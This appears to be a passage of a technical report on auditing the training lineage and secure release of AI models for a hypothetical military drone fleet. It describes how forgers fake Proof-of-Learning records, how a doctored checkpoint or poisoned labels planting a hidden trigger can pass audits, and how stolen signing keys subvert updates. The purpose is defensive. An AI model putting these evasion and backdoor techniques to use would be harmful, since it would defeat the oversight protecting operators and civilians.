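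Matching results are easier to get if both runs use the same kind of hardware. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry. Running attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, in deterministic mode can lower throughput by up to 37.9%, though better scheduling recovers some of that. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with making the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic, so the largest developers can do it. But the deterministic mode of PyTorch, the most common training software, gives matching results only within one release on one platform. *CertiSum* (2026) aims to make training identical across platforms and different ways of dividing the work, using four-bit numbers.

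An authority that expects to audit its drones' weights should therefore make deterministic training a contract requirement before the work begins. It should also archive the exact software used and keep access to the same model of GPU. Otherwise, an auditor ten years later may have the data and the code but no machine that can reproduce the weights.

If the auditor's hash doesn't match, either side could be at fault. *Verde* includes a procedure for finding out which one is, without a third full training run. The supplier and the auditor each send a referee the hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differ. Both sides rerun the stretch of training leading up to that pair, with more frequent checkpoints, until they isolate a single step and then a single operation within it. The referee recomputes only that operation. With 20 checkpoints at each stage, the two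 sides repeat less than 6% of the training. A legislature's technical office could act as referee with modest equipment, provided at least one side is honest.

### Repeating a sample

A sampled rerun checks only some of the segments between checkpoints. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed an early version, Proof-of-Learning, in 2021. As Arun and colleagues describe it, the trainer saves checkpoints and the auditor reruns the segments in which the weights changed most, assuming that honest training changes weights only a little at a time. Since reruns on other hardware seldom matched exactly, the auditor had to accept close matches.

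A forger who already has the finished weights can exploit that tolerance by inventing a series of checkpoints that lead up to them, keeping each step within the permitted error. The forger can also compute the largest steps honestly, knowing that the auditor will rerun only those. Srivastava and colleagues cite several papers from 2022 and 2023 that forged such records or showed that the checks fail, including Fang and colleagues' *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. The method also needed a lot of storage, at 2.78 GB per step for GPT-2.

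In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a different test, Proof-of-Training-Data. A model usually does slightly better on examples it has just trained on than on similar examples it hasn't seen yet. If a supplier declares that a segment used 500 particular images, the auditor can test the next checkpoint for that temporary advantage. The test resists several known attacks on Proof-of-Learning. But it works only for supervised learning, in which each example comes with a correct answer, and the temporary advantage may not always appear. Because the test checks for traces of the declared images, it could also miss a few undeclared ones mixed in with them.

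Arun and colleagues consider both methods suitable, at best, for low-value tasks. Reproducible training makes sampling much stronger because the auditor no longer needs a tolerance. The supplier first hands over the root of a Merkle tree of all its checkpoint hashes, so it can't alter them later. The auditor draws segments at random only after receiving the root. For each segment, she loads the starting checkpoint, trains on the declared batches, and compares the hash of her result with that of the next checkpoint. She also confirms that the last checkpoint is the approved file.

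Suppose the invented fleet's supplier saved enough checkpoints to make 1,000 segments, and 5 of them are false. If the auditor reruns *n* different segments, the chance that she misses all 5 is

$$\frac{(1000-n)(999-n)(998-n)(997-n)(996-n)}{1000\times 999\times 998\times 997\times 996}$$

The chance of missing every false segment is 5.04% with 449 reruns and 4.99% with 450. She must therefore rerun 450 segments, or 45% of the training, to have 95% confidence of catching at least one. She would need 57 reruns if 50 segments were false, and 950 if only one were.

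The case of a single false segment matters most, because a forger needs only one. He can train a doctored model in secret, report it as checkpoint 701, and train honestly from there. Random sampling is a weak defence against this, but replacing the weights may cause an unusually large change between two checkpoints, and the auditor can measure every such change without rerunning any training. It makes sense for her to rerun the segments with the largest changes, the final segments, and a random sample of the rest in every audit. The final segments are included because a late change leaves less honest training to undo it. If she needs to catch a single well-hidden false segment, a large enough random sample would take almost as much compute as a full rerun.

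Storage is a smaller obstacle. Restarting training requires the weights and the running averages that the training method keeps. For Adam, a common method, these averages take twice as much space as the weights. During training, two billion weights at four bytes each take 8 GB, so a full checkpoint takes 24 GB and 1,000 checkpoints take 24 TB.

### Records signed by hardware

Trusted hardware can produce the evidence during the original run, so nobody has to repeat it. Training runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that is isolated from the rest of the machine and can sign a report on what ran inside it. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues built such a system in *Laminator* (2024). A program in the isolated area hashes the data, the model's design and the training settings as it reads them, trains the model, and hashes the finished weights. The processor then signs all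 the hashes together. An auditor can check the signature without seeing the data or the weights.

Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the running time, for a tiny model that took 11 seconds in all. For models that took hours or days, they added 0.01% or less. But Laminator ran on ordinary Intel processors without a GPU, and its largest model had 14.7 million weights, less than 1% of the number in each invented drone.

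*PAL*M* extends the approach to larger models with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU that can both attest. Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so the program has to fetch examples from a disk, where an attacker might change a record even after the whole dataset has been hashed. PAL*M therefore hashes each record, together with its position number, when the program reads it. Training draws examples at random, so PAL*M combines the hashes in a way that gives the same total in any order.

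Training GPT-2 took about 6.7 hours. The record accounted for 0.014% of the total time when the dataset fitted in protected memory and 5.61% when it stayed on disk. For fine-tuning three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, it accounted for at most 2.27%. Like Laminator's, these figures compare the same work with and without the record, both in a trusted execution environment, so they exclude the overhead of the environment itself.

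A useful lineage needs a signed record for every stage. The supplier of the invented drones would clean and crop the raw images, train on them, and perhaps round the finished weights to two bytes each to fit them in 4 GB. Rounding creates a new file with a new hash, and without a record of that stage nothing connects the approved file to the training. *PAL*M* can attest data preparation and rounding as well as training. Rounding a model with 8 billion weights took about 5% longer with a record. Preparing a dataset on disk took about 60% longer, though the supplier does this only once per dataset.

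The weak point is physical access. PAL*M's design excludes attacks in which someone taps the memory connections or swaps a GPU, and a supplier that trains in its own building has ample opportunity to try them. Srivastava and colleagues note that a client loses all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan, one of PAL*M's developers, adds three limitations: leaks through side effects such as timing, attacks on the program while it runs, and the restriction to one processor and one GPU. The developers leave training across many machines to future work. A military customer could reduce the physical risk by requiring the supplier to train in a data centre guarded by government inspectors. It has to decide this before training starts, because the hardware can't sign a record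 of training that has already happened.

### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify a statement without seeing the private data behind it. To prove a training run, the supplier commits to its data and starting weights using values that work much like hashes. It then translates every step of the training into equations and produces a short proof that the committed data and weights satisfy them all. The auditor doesn't need to see the data or trust a chip manufacturer.

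The supplier needs a lot of computing to produce the proof. Arun and colleagues estimate that a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation itself. Kaizen, a 2024 system, is the usual reference point. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image model, while Srivastava's team reports 22 minutes for a batch of 16 images. At 15 minutes per step, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove.

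Newer systems are faster on narrower tasks. VeriDP, for example, proves that each training step followed a particular privacy method. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists its speed as 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core. At those rates, one pass through a million images would take between 4 and 98 days. VeriDP's largest model has 11.2 million weights, about 1/180 as many as the invented drone's, and memory is already the system's main limit.

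*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) saves work by proving only the training of an adapter. Each step takes 16.8 seconds to prove, or 31.2 seconds for an adapter twice the size. Proving 10,000 steps for the smaller adapter, one after another, would take about two days. The final proof is 4.1 MB, and a laptop checks it in less than a fifth of a second. This is practical for a planning server whose supplier adapts a known model to military use. However, the proof doesn't cover the training of the underlying model, which could already contain a hidden loyalty.

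Liang and colleagues consider that proving the full training of a large language model would take too much computation, so their method proves the finished model's test score instead. The supplier commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the supplier proves what score those weights achieve. Because the supplier commits first, it can't adjust the model to the questions. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. However, the proof contains no evidence of how the supplier trained the model, and a model with a secret trigger would pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in the questions.

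For the invented fleet, a proof of the whole training is not feasible. A model with two billion weights is small enough for a government laboratory to retrain, so a full deterministic rerun is the best evidence if the supplier will share its data. If it won't, attested training in a guarded data centre is the practical alternative. Both are harder when the supplier starts from a model that another company trained. The auditor can then verify every step from that model to the approved weights, but must rely on whatever records the other company kept to trace the starting model itself.

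### When the training data are corrupted

All four methods test only whether the declared data and code produced the weights, so bad data can pass every one of them. Suppose someone at a labelling contractor adds 300 pictures of lorries with a white stripe on the roof and labels them as missile launchers. The supplier doesn't notice and trains honestly on the whole set. A full rerun reproduces the weights exactly, a sampled rerun finds no false segment, the processor signs an accurate record, and a cryptographic proof passes. All 1,000 drones may then identify striped lorries as missile launchers. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their method, which guarantees that a computation took place but not that it was correct.

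A verified lineage establishes which images went into the model. An auditor who suspects the 300 pictures of striped lorries can delete them, retrain on the same hardware, and see whether the fault disappears. But the matching hashes give her no reason to suspect them, because faithfully rerunning the training on corrupted data reproduces the corruption exactly.

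## Signing and releasing the approved version

A drone checks digital signatures before it installs a release, because it must confirm that the manifest is genuine and reject everything else. Keeping a manifest in a government file does not control what the drone runs.

In the invented air force, a release starts when a technician freezes the manifest. She adds a version number, the type of drone it is for, and a date after which drones should not install it. Any later correction, even to a comment, requires a new manifest with a new number. She then sends the manifest and the files to each body that has to sign.

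Each body should hash the files on its own computer before signing, because an official who approves whatever hash appears on the technician's screen has not checked the files. The testers compare the hashes with the ones they took from the drones they flew, and the lawyers confirm that the configuration is the one they reviewed. Each body then signs with a secret key that never leaves a tamper-resistant device.

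The air force publishes the files, manifest and signatures together on a server. The server holds no signing key, so an intruder who takes it over can withhold or damage a release but cannot forge one. At the depot, the drone checks the signatures against public keys that the factory installed. It then checks the version number, drone type and date, and finally the hash of every file. It writes the release to a spare storage area and switches over only if every check passes.

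### One signing key or several

If a single key signs releases, whoever holds or steals it can put any software on all 1,000 drones. Under a threshold scheme, the drone instead accepts a release only if at least *k* of *n* key holders have signed it. The key holders could be the developer, the test organisation, the air force, the legal authority and an independent inspectorate. A rogue release then needs *k* colluders, and any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block a release by refusing to sign.

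For the times below, we assume that the bodies work in parallel and that the developer takes 1 hour to check and sign, the testers 4, the air force 6, the lawyers 24 and the inspectorate 48.

| Rule | Holders needed for a rogue release | Holders needed to block a release | Time to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key, held by the developer | 1 | 1 | 1 hour |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 | 6 hours |
| Four of five | 4 | 2 | 24 hours |
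| All five | 5 | 1 | 48 hours |

Requiring three of five keys to sign a release looks like a good compromise, and it protects well against theft. If a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any given key in a year, and thefts are independent, the chance of losing three or more that year is about 0.12%. One flaw in a signing device that all five bodies bought from the same maker would undo that protection.

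Under this rule, an urgent release would also never wait for the lawyers or the inspectorate, because the developer, the testers and the air force sign fastest. And a defence minister who commands the testers, the air force and the lawyers controls three keys, enough to approve a release alone. It would be safer to require the inspectorate's signature plus any two others, though this would mean a 48-hour wait and let the inspectorate block any release. Nuclear forces apply a related principle by forbidding anyone to handle a weapon alone.

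Engineers can build a threshold in two ways. The simpler is to give each body its own key and have the drone count valid signatures. The other is to split one key into shares. For example, suppose the secret is 7, hidden in the formula 7 + 2*x* + *x*². The five holders receive the values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three holders can work out the formula, and so the secret, but two can't rule out any possible secret. Real schemes use far larger numbers, and the better ones produce a signature without assembling the key in one place. But a split key produces a single signature that doesn't show who took part. For weapons, separate keys seem better, because an investigator can see which bodies signed, and the extra signatures add only a few kilobytes to 4 GB of weights.

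### What model signing covers

Civilian publishers already sign models, usually with one key. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced a free tool that signs and checks models of any format or size. The tool stores the OpenSSF manifest and its signature in a separate file, without changing the model. Publishers can sign with their own keys or certificates, or with Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to a login identity through a short-lived certificate, leaving no long-lived key to steal. The tool also works with keys held in hardware devices, according to the package page for *model-signing 1.1.1*.

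According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the chipmaker has used the format since March 2025 for all its own models in its online catalogue. It signs each model just before publication. A customer downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs the tool. Under NVIDIA's instructions, all three come from the catalogue service, so an intruder who controlled that service might replace them together. Installing the public keys at the factory protects a drone against this.

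*Signing ML Artifacts*, issued in September 2025 by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, warns that an insider could alter a model after training ends but before it is signed for publication. It recommends signing the model at both points and again after every transformation, such as rounding the weights. Users should check the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it into memory. Other parties can attach their own signed statements about the same model, which would suit a tester or a legal authority. But the user's policy determines whose statements count, so an air force that wants a three-of-five rule must write it into the drone's installer.

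An entry in Sigstore's *Releases* describes an option to ignore unlisted files, but a drone's installer should never use it because it has to reject those files. A signature doesn't make a model safe, so *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) recommends also scanning models for malicious code. An old signature also remains valid, so last year's flawed model still passes the check after a corrected version is released.

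### Rollback and withheld updates

The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for distributing software, addresses outdated versions by dividing authority among four roles with separate keys.

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys are | What a thief could do with its keys alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of every role, and how many must sign | Offline, in safes | Replace every other key |
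| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of approved files | Preferably offline | Approve a rogue file, but not deliver it |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets list | Offline or on a server | Nothing without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | A short-lived pointer to the latest snapshot | On a server, signing daily or more often | Hide new releases for a time |

An updating drone first reads the timestamp file, which identifies the current snapshot. The snapshot identifies the current list of approved files. The drone rejects any of these that has expired or has a lower version number than the one it last accepted. The approved manifest should be signed under the targets role, so that it needs signatures from a minimum number of that role's keys. If someone steals a key, the root holders sign a new list of keys, which the drone can accept without going back to the factory.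 It accepts the list only if enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones signed it.

Suppose release 7 of the example fleet's software misidentifies an ambulance as a missile launcher, and release 8 corrects the error. An attacker could bring the error back by installing a saved copy of release 7, because its signature is still valid. The drone can block this rollback by rejecting any version number lower than the highest it has accepted, provided it stores that number where an attacker can't reset it, such as in a hardware counter that only counts upwards.

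The drone should keep release 7 in its spare storage and advance the counter only after release 8 has started correctly, so it can return to release 7 if release 8 won't start. If a serious fault in release 8 appears a month later, the signing bodies can approve release 7's files again as release 9. That takes as many signatures as any other release, so neither an attacker nor a well-meaning crew can restore the old version alone.

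An attacker can also block updates without altering the drone's software. Expiry dates limit how long this goes unnoticed. If each timestamp file lasts seven days, a drone that goes a week without a newer one can no longer treat its version as current. The drone needs a trustworthy clock, because an attacker who turns the clock back can make the drone accept an expired file. Ordinary loss of contact can also cause a file to expire, so the air force must decide separately what a drone with an expired file may still do.

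Uptane extends TUF to cars, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. It uses two repositories. The image repository lists all approved software, and its main keys stay offline. The director repository runs online and selects the software for each vehicle. A computer that performs the full check installs a file only if both repositories list the same hash. An intruder who controls the director can choose among approved files, perhaps in an incompatible combination, but can't add a new one. Simpler computers may check only the director's signature, which gives them much less protection.

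This division would suit the invented fleet, whose drones share a release but have individual camera calibrations. The five bodies would sign the common release for the image repository. The calibration workshop would sign its calibration files for the same repository, and could sign nothing else there. The director would match each calibration file to the right drone. Uptane vehicles also send the director a signed list of what each computer has installed, though a compromised computer may report falsely.

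### A log of every release

Even with a strict threshold, the required key holders could secretly sign a second version for 30 of the drones. A transparency log can expose this. The operator can only add entries to the log, and the entries form a Merkle tree. The installer requires proof that a release is in the log, so the second version would have to be logged too, and anyone monitoring the log would see an entry for a release that the authority never announced. For a log of a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

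The log makes a rogue release detectable if someone is monitoring it, but does not prevent the release. A dishonest log operator could also show the drones one list and the inspectors another. To prevent this, independent witnesses check that each new version of the tree contains everything in the previous one, then sign its root. The drones accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed.

Web browsers rely on public logs for website certificates, and Sigstore runs one for software. A public log could reveal sensitive information about a classified programme even if it recorded only hashes. The timing of entries could reveal a rush of updates before an operation. An adversary could also work out the contents of a small file from its hash. If a configuration file had only 945 possible combinations, an adversary who knew its format could hash them all and see which one matched. Adding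 a long random number to the file before hashing prevents such guessing, and publishing at fixed intervals, with dummy entries when there is no release, hides the timing.

A restricted log is more practical. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) confirm in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the format works with private Sigstore installations as well as the public one, so nothing technical stops a classified programme from running its own. But if the air force both operates the log and supplies all its witnesses, it can rewrite the log's history. At least one witness should therefore sit outside the chain of command, for example in the technical office of a legislative committee with cleared staff.

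### Signatures that must last for decades

All of these defences fail if someone can forge a signature. RSA, long the most common signature method, relies on the difficulty of factoring, which here means finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to give a product. A small product such as 3,233 is easy to split into 53 and 61, but the product in a real key has hundreds of digits. Anyone who factors it can compute the secret key.

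*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) records that Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, with the company's AI model Claude on 19 September 2026. The previous record, 862 bits, had been set 16 days earlier. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the work ran on idle graphics processors and that ordinary computers still cannot factor 2048-bit keys. By the usual formula for the best known factoring method, a 1024-bit key takes roughly 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2048-bit key about 35 billion times as much.

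Thirty times is within reach of a government, and the cost is falling. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents found cheaper ways both to factor 1024-bit keys and to forge signatures under them. A threshold gives little protection if all five bodies use 1024-bit RSA, because an attacker who can break one key can break three for about three times the cost, without any colluders.

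Keys built into old products are the most exposed. In *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, McPherrin (2026) describes finding a 512-bit key in a 1999 release of the Netscape browser and factoring it on a desktop computer. Netscape had removed the key in 2002, so factoring it did no harm. But a weapon's first start-up check may use a key in permanent memory, and a software update cannot remove that key.

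A large quantum computer would break RSA of any practical size, along with the elliptic-curve signatures that have replaced it in many products. The US National Security Agency (NSA) therefore requires quantum-resistant algorithms for national security systems, a legal category that includes equipment integral to a weapon. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new acquisitions must use these algorithms from 1 January 2027. Software and firmware, the low-level code built into a device, must be signed only with the new algorithms by 2030, according to the NSA wording in Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024). *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026* reports that the Department of War requires all its systems to support such algorithms by the end of 2030 or leave service, and to use them by the end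 of 2031, with some exceptions.

The approved algorithms listed in slides by the NSA's Morgan Stern (2026) include SHA-384 and SHA-512 for general hashing, so an American weapon's manifest would use one of those instead of SHA-256. For signing firmware, the recommended algorithm is LMS, which relies only on hashes. In the simplest signature of this kind, the signer picks two random numbers for each bit of a message and publishes the hash of each number. To sign, she reveals the first number if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. A forger would have to reverse a hash to find the numbers she kept back.

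If she signs a second message with the same numbers, she reveals more of them, and a forger can combine the two signatures into a new one. LMS therefore joins many one-time keys in a Merkle tree whose root is the public key, and the signing device must never use the same key twice, even after someone restores it from a backup. A tree of 1,024 keys lasts almost 20 years at one release a week. But if the air force signs a separate mission file for each of 1,000 drones every day, even a tree of about a million keys runs out in under three years. ML-DSA-87, an approved algorithm that doesn't limit the number of signatures in this way, would suit mission files better. *New FAQ for CNSA 2.0* (Stern, 2024) confirms that it can sign software and firmware too.

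ML-DSA is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, found that breaking the current standards with this attack would take vastly more computation than with older attacks, which are already far from practical. The group still expects improvements, and recommends combining algorithms based on different mathematics and making each one replaceable. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods, but said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards.

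For a drone that may serve into the 2050s, the start-up code should therefore require both an LMS and an ML-DSA signature, so that a forger must break both. Designers should also leave spare memory and processing power for a later algorithm. NSA (2026) warns that the algorithms behind firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and tells owners to plan to replace hardware where necessary. If the invented drones' only start-up key were 1024-bit RSA in permanent memory, the air force would have to fit new electronics to all 1,000 drones.

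## Stolen signing keys and tampered build systems

A drone that checks every signature correctly will still install malicious software if an attacker has stolen the signing keys or altered the file before it was signed. Attackers have done both to commercial software, and in other cases have taken over the servers that distribute updates.

| Point of failure | Case | Entry point | Reach | Time undetected and discovery |
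|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Stuxnet, 2010 | Keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware makers | About 100,000 computers, mostly in Iran | About a year; an antivirus firm examined a client's faulty computers |
| Credentials | Flame, 2012 | Forged Microsoft certificate | About 1,000 computers | At least two years; Kaspersky was looking for other malware |
| Credentials | Storm-0558, 2023 | Stolen Microsoft key from 2016 | 22 organisations, over 500 people | About a month; the US State Department noticed odd entries in its email logs |
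| Credentials | MSI, 2023 | Extortionists' break-in at a computer maker | Keys for over 100 products | The extortionists published the keys |
| Credentials | PKfail, 2024 | Test key left in finished products | Over 800 device models | 12 years; the security firm Binarly examined the firmware |
| Credentials | Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Stolen developer logins | Over 500 JavaScript packages | About a day; developers noticed altered packages |
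| Credentials | LiteLLM, 2026 | Leaked master key | Users of version 1.107.0 | Disclosed in October 2026 |
| Source or build | SolarWinds, 2020 | Build server | Up to 18,000 customers | Almost nine months; the security firm FireEye investigated its own break-in |
| Source or build | 3CX, 2023 | Employee's infected computer | Unknown share of 600,000 customer companies | Several weeks; customers' security software raised alarms |
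| Source or build | xz, 2024 | Trusted volunteer maintainer | Test versions of several Linux systems | Five weeks; an engineer noticed slow logins |
| Source or build | Ultralytics, 2024 | Automated build service | Users of two versions | About half a day; users compared the package with its source |
| Release channel | Viasat, 2022 | Misconfigured remote-access device | Tens of thousands of satellite modems | The modems failed at once |
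| Release channel | "1001" firmware, 2025 | Developers' servers | Terminals at Russian drone service centres | The attackers displayed a message |
| Release channel | Notepad++, 2025 | Web hosting company | A few selected users | About six months; victims traced break-ins to the updater |
| Release channel | Quantum Systems, 2026 | Company network | Customers' servers, but no drones | Late October; an inspection found the malware |

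Most figures for the older cases come from the organizations that investigated them: Symantec for Stuxnet, Kaspersky for Flame, the US Cyber Safety Review Board for Storm-0558, Binarly for MSI and PKfail, and Mandiant for 3CX. SolarWinds and Viasat published their own accounts.

### Stolen, forged and forgotten keys

Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Some of its files carried valid signatures from two hardware makers, Realtek and JMicron, so Windows accepted them. Nobody at the plant had approved those files, so a manifest check that rejected every unlisted file would have stopped them, unless the attackers had bypassed it with one of the then unknown Windows flaws that Stuxnet also used. Stuxnet also showed operators recordings of normal readings, and when engineers read back the code in the centrifuge controllers, it returned the original version.

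The makers of Flame, a spying program, used a collision attack that a dishonest supplier could also use against a manifest. They obtained Microsoft's signature on a harmless certificate and copied it to a second certificate with the same MD5 hash, which let them pass Flame off as a Windows update. Researchers had publicly demonstrated this kind of forgery in 2008, so retiring MD5 promptly would have prevented the attack.

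Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that it links to China. The key the group stole signed login tokens, not software, and Microsoft has never established how the group got it. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw led the email service for governments and companies to accept it too. To prevent the same kind of failure, each drone in the invented example must itself enforce the limit on what the calibration workshop can sign. The State Department caught the intrusion because it paid for more detailed logs and had written its own alert. An air force could do something similar by comparing the signatures its drones have accepted with the signing bodies' records. A signature missing from those records would reveal a stolen key.

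The MSI leak included keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a computer's first start-up code. The matching public keys are fixed in the chips, so MSI could not replace them in computers it had already sold. In PKfail, manufacturers shipped devices with a firmware supplier's sample key, whose certificate was labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and somebody later leaked the private half. Comparing the installed keys with a list of approved ones would have revealed the error, so a drone's manifest should list the public keys the drone accepts as well as its files.

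Recent attacks on shared software packages have relied heavily on stolen credentials. Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself), used each developer's stolen credentials to publish infected versions of that developer's other packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript software. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, reports that another worm hit both npm and PyPI, the equivalent library for Python, in September 2026. This worm activated when someone ran the code normally, so a scan limited to the installation step could have missed it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports that Amazon attributes a surge in such attacks to a North Korean group, and describes how AI helps the attackers disguise their code.

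LiteLLM passes requests to language models from different companies, so a military planning server could plausibly depend on it. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces an attack on LiteLLM to a master key that nobody had revoked, which gave the attackers access to tokens for GitHub, where developers store code and run automated builds. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that they used stolen tokens to submit malicious releases and approve them. According to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026), the affected version stole credentials whenever Python started and could download further code. A separate approval step gives little protection if the same thief can supply the approval, so the bodies that sign a drone release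 need separate devices and networks as well as separate keys.

### Tampering before the signature

SolarWinds makes network-monitoring software. Attackers put a program on its build server, the machine that turns source code into a finished product. During each build, the program replaced one source file with a doctored copy, then restored the original. Developers who read the source afterwards saw nothing wrong, and SolarWinds signed the result with its genuine key. The attackers then broke into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies.

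Requiring several signatures would not have helped if every signer had received the same doctored file. In the hypothetical air force, the testers would have flown the doctored build, hashed it and confirmed that the release matched what they had tested. To detect the tampering, someone would have had to build the program again on a different machine and compare the results.

The break-in at 3CX, which makes telephone software, began when an employee installed another company's tainted program, a discontinued trading application, on a personal computer. That application also carried its maker's valid signature. From that computer, North Korean attackers reached 3CX's build systems. When customers' security software flagged the new 3CX release, some people initially took the warnings for false alarms.

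The attacker who put a backdoor in xz, a small compression library included in most Linux systems, was one of its maintainers. Using the name Jia Tan, the attacker contributed useful work for more than two years, gained the right to publish releases, and then added code that gave hidden access to other people's servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. Part of the malicious code was in the published source archive but not in the public repository where developers review changes. Comparing the two would have exposed it, though such archives often contain harmless extra files.

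Ultralytics publishes YOLO, a popular program for detecting objects in images, which is also the invented drone's main task. In December 2024, attackers tampered with Ultralytics' automated build service and added a cryptocurrency miner to the package. Users noticed that the package on PyPI contained code missing from the public source. The package still had a valid record of origin, which correctly listed Ultralytics' own build service as its source.

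### Military release channels

The best-documented recent military case involves Quantum Systems, a German company whose Vector reconnaissance drones serve in the German and Ukrainian forces. According to Militarnyi's *Cyberattack on Quantum Systems* (2026), attackers disguised malware as an update to Qbase, the drones' flight-planning program, and placed it on the company's update server. The malware spread to servers belonging to the German armed forces and other customers before an inspection found it. It did not reach the drones, but the German forces temporarily grounded all their Quantum Systems aircraft.

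Quantum Systems confirms that it detected an attack by "hostile actors" in late October 2026. dpa-AFX's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Drohnenfirma Quantum* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Bamberg are investigating unknown suspects. The details of how far the malware spread are less certain and come from the magazine Der Spiegel, which relied on security sources, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Alman İHA üreticisi Quantum Systems'e siber saldırı*.

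Militarnyi doesn't report whether the fake update had a valid signature. If the signature was valid, the attackers had reached the signing key or the build system. Otherwise, customers' servers accepted a file they should have rejected. An attacker who controls a planning program can also change the routes and boundaries it sends to a drone without touching the drone's own software. In the invented fleet, the schema of permitted values would limit such changes, provided each drone enforces the schema itself.

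Nobody has shown that the attackers altered any firmware in the July 2025 attack on "1001", though it is sometimes taken for a case of tampering. Russian volunteers wrote the "1001" software to adapt Chinese DJI drones for war. Technicians install it at service centres from special laptops, or terminals, that receive updates from a central server. Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* reports that the attackers broke into the servers, displayed a false message on the terminals and switched the servers off. The developers told technicians to stop using the terminals. Shakirov estimates that the stoppage could have held up 500 to 560 drone conversions a day.

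Most of the evidence comes from the developers, who have an interest in playing down the damage. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that they called the risk of malicious code in the firmware "extremely low". They later told users that they had found no changes in firmware installed during the week before the attack. That check would not rule out earlier tampering by an intruder who already had access. The number of drones at risk is also uncertain. The developers claimed 200,000 conversions by March 2025 and the service centres claimed 250,000 by the end of May, but Shakirov notes that the analyst Sam Bendett had called an earlier claim of 90,000 unverifiable. Nobody had claimed responsibility when the two accounts appeared. Shakirov considers Ukrainian intelligence a reasonable guess, partly because it had claimed an attack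 in February 2024 that stopped users of another Russian project from updating their drone controllers.

Service centres with an independent copy of the firmware's approved hashes could have checked their own terminals and perhaps resumed work sooner. Limits set by a manufacturer can also lead operators to replace its firmware. The "1001" firmware removes DJI's height limits, no-fly zones and identification signal, and Shakirov reports that users cannot undo the change. Even if the true number is well below the claims, thousands of operators deliberately replaced DJI's firmware because it restricted them.

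The attack on Viasat used genuine commands instead of a fake update. On the morning of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, attackers entered the management network of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite service, which Ukrainian forces used, and sent commands that erased essential data from customers' modems. Viasat found no sign that anyone had altered the modems' software beforehand. Signed releases would not have prevented the attack, because the modems accepted commands from anyone who controlled the management network. A drone should therefore require signatures on destructive maintenance commands as well as on new software.

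The updater for Notepad++, a text editor, did not properly check signatures, so attackers who had broken into the editor's hosting company could send selected users a malicious file. Because everyone else received the genuine update, few people could have noticed. The signature checks that the developer later added would have stopped the attack.

### Keeping keys in hardware

Realtek's and MSI's keys would have been much harder to copy if the companies had kept them in tamper-resistant devices, as the invented air force's signing bodies do. Since June 2023, industry rules have required hardware protection for the private keys of publicly trusted code-signing certificates.

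An attacker who controls the attached computer can still send the device a malicious file to sign. Defenders can end this access by disconnecting the device, but a copied key remains useful to a thief until every drone is updated to reject it. Keeping the key in hardware would not have helped SolarWinds, whose own staff and systems used the key as intended.

### Building the same program twice

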